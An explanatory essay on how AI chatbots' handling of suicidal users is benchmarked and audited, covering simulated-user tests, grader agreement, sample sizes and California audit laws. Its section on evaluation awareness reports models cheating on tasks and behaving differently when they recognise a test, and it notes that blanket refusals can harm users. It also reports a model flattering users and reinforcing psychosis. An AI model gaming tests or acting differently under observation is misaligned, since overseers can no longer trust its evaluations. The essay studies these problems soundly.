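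In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 on newer models from five companies. They sent each question through the company's consumer app and through its application programming interface (API), which other businesses use to build a model into their own products. The models directly answered the most dangerous questions 4.6 percent of the time in the apps and 24.8 percent of the time through the API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one question about firearms all 100 times through the API and never in the app. ChatGPT answered that question more often in the app (25 times) than through the API (once).

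A good score for a company's own app is therefore weak evidence about a startup's therapy app that runs on the same model. The startup would have to test its own product, with its own instructions and safety filters in place.

The scoring in these studies is crude because it records only whether the chatbot answered. In 100 attempts, Grok's app never directly answered a question from someone who had suicidal thoughts and wanted advice. A regulator who counted refusals would give the app a perfect score, but a counselor who deflected a client that way would have failed at the job. Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing can itself do harm.

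Fixed questions work best for checking a narrow prohibition, such as the rule against giving out information on lethal methods. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found that most studies of how chatbots respond to suicidal users still rely on a single scripted message. Such a test can't show whether an assistant would ask the man at midnight about suicide, because he never raises the subject. The test also ends before the assistant could follow up.

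### How a simulated conversation works

Newer tests have one AI model play the user and another grade the conversation. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe an open-source test of this kind from Spring Health, a mental health company. It covers only suicide risk and works in four steps:

1. Clinicians approve 100 imaginary users. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. They also differ in age, isolation, past suicidal thoughts and how readily they talk about them.
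2. A language model plays each user in two separate conversations with the chatbot, for up to 30 turns. Early versions wrote long, polite paragraphs, so the researchers told the model to write more like a real user and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful.
3. A second model reads the transcript and works through up to 35 questions, nearly all of them yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, gave suitable support and was honest about the limits of AI. The most serious faults come first, and the first fault the model finds settles the rating for that part.
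4. Software adds up how often each part met best practice, fell somewhat short or had high potential for harm.

The results are only useful if the grading model agrees with clinicians, so clinicians grade some of the same transcripts. Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two people each pass 90 percent of replies at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa:

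κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If those two people agreed 91 percent of the time, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On VERA-MH's chance-corrected measure, clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the grading model agreed with them at least as closely. That is good agreement for this kind of judgment, and it shows that different graders apply the rules similarly, but not that following the rules prevents deaths.

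The imaginary users are a weaker part of the method. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of an earlier version of VERA-MH, clinicians read the simulated conversations and rated each user's risk and how openly the user talked about it. Risk usually came through as intended, but openness matched the instructions exactly in only a minority of conversations. Most of the mismatches were small. Openness matters because an assistant most needs to recognize users who hide their risk, as Sophie Rottenberg hid her plans from her therapist.

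### What the 2026 benchmarks found

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest test of this kind. A model plays 200 patients, some in no danger and others dealing with suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes all at once. The researchers tested 33 models under 125 combinations of instructions and settings. GPT-5.5 scored highest overall, with 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk, with 96.11. Both models' developers have since released newer ones.

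Nearly every model did well on clinical judgment, where the average score was 99.8. Scores for exploring risk were lower, with an average of 79.9 and a low of 22.1. Exploring risk includes asking how immediate the danger is and what protects the person. So a model can sound caring and sensible without asking the questions a counselor would ask. The assistant at midnight had the same fault. It asked only whether tonight felt worse than last night.

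Vowels and colleagues also compared each model's results with and without instructions to act therapeutically. The instructions improved how models handled risk in 24 comparisons and worsened it in 37. The largest gains came from weak models. A company building a therapy app can't assume that telling a strong model to behave like a therapist will make it safer.

Models look much worse in *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test built at the data company Scale AI. Clinicians wrote the users' messages for 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of these requirements by weight, and the median model met 71.4 percent. In 35.3 percent of conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it still left out at least one step toward help that the clinicians wanted.

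That last figure overstates the problem, because 94.5 percent of the 200 incomplete conversations the researchers examined offered the user some route to human help. Longer replies tended to score higher, and a simple adjustment for length moved Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh. Every conversation required a safety disclaimer. The median model met that requirement only 8.3 percent of the time, and some researchers think such reminders can hurt a distressed person.

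| | VERA-MH | K-Bench | DistressBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the user's messages | A model playing 100 characters | A model playing 200 patients | Clinicians, who wrote them in advance |
| Length | Up to 30 turns | Up to 20 turns | One to five user messages |
| Agreement between clinicians | 0.77, corrected for chance | 89.4% of items | 0.64, corrected for chance |
| Agreement between clinicians and grading models | At least 0.77, corrected for chance | 94.2% of items | 0.73, corrected for chance |
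| Access to the test | Open to anyone | Private | Half public, half private |

K-Bench's agreement figures include agreement by chance, which is high when nearly every model passes, so they can't be compared directly with the others. Its researchers also checked that their simulated patients wrote like real people, but the 50 real conversations they used included nobody at risk, because the earlier studies that supplied them had excluded such users.

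A regulator could make the same model look nearly perfect or clearly deficient, depending on which benchmark it chose. K-Bench seems more useful for checking whether an assistant asks about danger, because its simulated patients can answer. DistressBench is better for checking whether the reply includes the specific help a clinician would want.

Whether to publish the test is also a difficult choice. VERA-MH is public, so anyone can inspect and criticize it, but a company can also train its model on the test's 100 characters. K-Bench prevents this by keeping its questions private, but a company facing a fine for failing a secret test would have good reason to object. DistressBench keeps half of its questions private, which is a sensible compromise.

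### OpenAI's own figures

Companies can test their assistants with far more data than outsiders have. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results from more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated grading scored an updated GPT-5 model as following the company's rules in 91 percent of them, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The figure rose from 27 to 92 percent for conversations showing signs of psychosis or mania, and from 50 to 97 percent for those showing emotional reliance on the chatbot.

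OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so a score of 91 percent doesn't mean the model mishandled 9 percent of all suicidal users. The size of the improvements is harder to interpret because OpenAI also wrote the rules and built the grader. Its clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so an outside auditor with different clinicians might grade many of the replies differently.

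An auditor could allow for that disagreement by counting a reply as a failure only if nearly all the clinicians who read it judged it outside the range of competent practice. This would give a lower failure rate than OpenAI's method, but a company would find that rate much harder to dispute.

### Why long conversations are harder to test

A tester can write a user's first message in advance but can't easily write the tenth, because it depends on what the assistant has said. If the script has a user thank the assistant for suggesting that he call his sister, the message makes no sense when the assistant suggested nothing. A simulated user avoids this problem by responding to what the assistant says, but then the conversations differ, and one model may do better than another only because its simulated user was easier to help.

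Clinicians also struggle to say where a long conversation went wrong. When Rein and colleagues asked them to mark individual replies as safe or unsafe, the clinicians' agreement was about 0.03, barely better than chance. On the same conversations, their agreement was 0.64 when they checked the final reply against a list of requirements. The researchers dropped their measure of how models deteriorate from turn to turn. A court would have the same difficulty deciding which night the assistant should have asked the man about suicide.

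A small failure rate also adds up over many replies. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in one reply out of 1,000 and writes the man 30 replies a night. After ten nights and 300 replies, the chance of at least one serious mistake is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a model that has started to go along with a delusion will probably keep doing so.

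The few tests of very long conversations are small and adversarial. Rein and colleagues include 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one small Google model misbehave. They succeeded in 18. Most often the model flattered the user, but it also encouraged dependence or reinforced psychosis. These results show how that model can fail, but not how often ordinary users would see it happen.

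None of the three main benchmarks tests an assistant over ten separate nights. VERA-MH treats each conversation independently, and K-Bench stops after one. A proper test would let the assistant use its memory feature and simulate what the man does between conversations, including the walk with his sister. It would also have to run on the finished product. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for testing models through an API, when companion products add their own instructions and try to keep users engaged.

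### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave differently if it suspects that the suicidal user in a test isn't real. That would add to a wider problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release, reports that AI systems are losing several of the properties that let people monitor them. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts it audited, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

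A model may behave better or worse when it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports the opposite pattern, with all six models studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

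These experiments involved AI agents carrying out tasks, and counseling may be different. But if the purpose of the test is what matters, a conversation in which the user announces a plan to die makes that purpose obvious. A model could respond well in that test and still miss a real user who only hints at such a plan. Testers could reduce this risk by mixing in ordinary conversations about recipes and spreadsheets and by letting signs of despair appear slowly. They could also compare test results with similar real conversations, as Hsu and Arnesen did for agents, but normally only the company can do that.

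### How many tests would be enough

Even a realistic test needs a very large number of conversations to rule out rare failures. If an assistant fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent conversations without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough conversations to make a perfect run unlikely at that rate:

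0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The tester therefore needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4,700. The last column of the table below assumes one million conversations a week with people at risk, which is close to OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free conversations needed | Failures a week at that rate |
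|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 |

An assistant could pass 3,000 test conversations in a row and still fail 1,000 people a week. VERA-MH recommends 200 conversations, of which only about 180 involve a user at risk. An assistant could pass all of them and still have a failure rate of about 1.7 percent, or 17,000 failures a week.

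Grading the conversations is a bigger obstacle than the cost of running them. Belli and colleagues estimate that a full VERA-MH test of one company's model costs around $220, so 3,000 similar conversations might cost a little over $3,000. But if the grading model catches only 80 percent of failures, the tester needs about 3,750 conversations with no flagged failures instead of 3,000. If it wrongly fails 1 percent of good conversations, clinicians have to read about 30 false alarms before anyone can conclude that the run had no failures.

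The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Three thousand conversations with the same 100 imaginary users are not a random sample, and repeating them mostly shows how the assistant treats those 100 characters. If nobody thought to simulate some kind of real user, such as a man with bipolar disorder who writes about wanting to "come home" to God, no number of repetitions will show whether the assistant fails such a user.

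### Auditing real conversations

Using real logs avoids the problem of invented users but puts real users' privacy at risk. An outside auditor could have clinicians read transcripts, with names removed, on the company's computers and let them take away only counts and descriptions of failures. Removing names doesn't fully protect people, because an account of a divorce or an illness can identify someone. The company should at least tell users that such audits happen.

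Random sampling would expose a huge number of unrelated conversations to auditors. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, an auditor would have to look through the chats of two million users to find 3,000 such users. It would be more practical to start with conversations that the company's software has flagged. But a sample of only flagged conversations leaves out everyone the software missed, and those users may have received the worst care. A fair audit would also include a smaller random sample of unflagged conversations, weighted toward long and late-night ones.

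*Beyond Simulations* shows that a company's logs can support a study of this kind. It covers 20,000 real conversations with Ash, the therapy app that blocked users in Illinois, and repeats McBain's 30 questions. Even 20,000 conversations may contain few emergencies. If one in 100 involved suicidal thoughts, the auditor would have 200 relevant cases, and finding no failures among them would rule out only a failure rate above about 1.5 percent. People who choose a therapy app may also write about their problems more openly than people who use a general-purpose assistant.

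Logs record what the assistant wrote but usually not what happened to the user afterward. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. To measure outcomes, researchers could ask users for permission to contact them a month later. A company could also show two groups of users different versions of a reply and compare how many in each group contacted a crisis line, though this would raise ethical questions if the company had reason to think one version was worse.

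### Incident reports and SB 243

Reports of individual failures can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The lawsuits over ChatGPT have already revealed some by making public long conversations that outsiders would not otherwise have seen. But plaintiffs' lawyers choose which cases to bring and which messages to quote, so lawsuits can't show how often an assistant fails. The record would be more complete if companies had to tell a regulator whenever they learned of a death or serious injury that followed conversations about suicide, though they would still miss many cases.

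California's SB 243 requires yearly counts of crisis referrals, but these will be hard to interpret. A high count could mean that an assistant noticed many people in danger or that it gave the hotline number to anyone who sounded sad. A falling count is just as ambiguous. The law sensibly bars the reports from including information that identifies users, but they would be far more informative if they also gave the number of conversations that needed a referral and didn't get one, which a company can estimate only by auditing its own logs.

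### California's laws on audits

Two laws that California passed in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a system for independent organizations to audit AI. According to WilmerHale, California is the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. Neither law appears to be aimed at counseling. An auditor could examine how an assistant treats suicidal users, but it would need a standard to check against, and no state appears to have adopted one for AI counseling. Without one, a company could truthfully advertise that it had passed an audit even if the audit barely covered counseling.

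SB 1119 is narrower but more relevant, because it requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. An auditor could hardly judge whether a companion was safe for children without looking at suicide, self-harm and dependence, so these audits will probably check some of a counselor's duties. They may also cover general-purpose assistants, if the law defines companion chatbots as broadly as SB 243 does. But the audits focus on minors, not adults like the man at midnight.

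SB 1119 also allows a child to sue over actual harm from a violation, or a parent to sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale reports that the state's other new AI and privacy laws leave enforcement to public officials. The right to sue gives companies a strong reason to fix problems an auditor finds, because a family could use an ignored warning as evidence. It also gives them a reason to hire a lenient auditor. Who chooses and pays the auditor may therefore matter as much as what the law requires the auditor to check.

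Some psychiatrists want the checks to come earlier. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* argues that AI companies should have to show that their products are safe before releasing them to the public. Testing before release can catch common failures, but given the sample sizes above, a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will usually appear only after release.

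### How licensing boards check human clinicians

No one requires human therapists to prove a failure rate anything like 1 in 1,000. Licensing boards check them thoroughly at the start by requiring degrees, exams and supervised practice. California, for example, requires marriage and family therapists to complete 3,000 hours of supervised experience. Once licensed, therapists take continuing education courses, but no one from the board normally watches them work. The board mostly waits for a complaint, or for news of a malpractice settlement or criminal conviction.

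A therapist who sees 25 clients a week would need about two and a half years to complete 3,000 sessions, and most of those clients would not be suicidal. Even if every session were recorded, a therapist's career might be too short to measure a failure rate that low. The human therapists in the study by Moore and colleagues fell short 7 percent of the time. A court that demanded near-perfection from an assistant would be setting a standard that no one has shown clinicians can meet.

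Complaints would work badly as the main check on assistants. A user who has come to depend on a chatbot, or whose delusion it has encouraged, may not think anything is wrong. A family may not know the conversations exist. Sophie Rottenberg's parents found her chatbot conversations about five months after she died. A user who does complain may not know which version of the model wrote a reply or whether the company has since replaced it, whereas a therapist's client can tell a board who caused the harm.

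An investigator looking into an assistant could have better evidence than a licensing board usually gets. A board often has to choose between a client's memory of a session and the therapist's brief notes, while the company that runs the assistant may have a full transcript. A fault in an assistant can also affect every user until the company corrects it, whereas a careless therapist harms some of the few dozen people in one practice. The company can test a correction before releasing it by replaying the conversations that went wrong and checking whether the new version does better.
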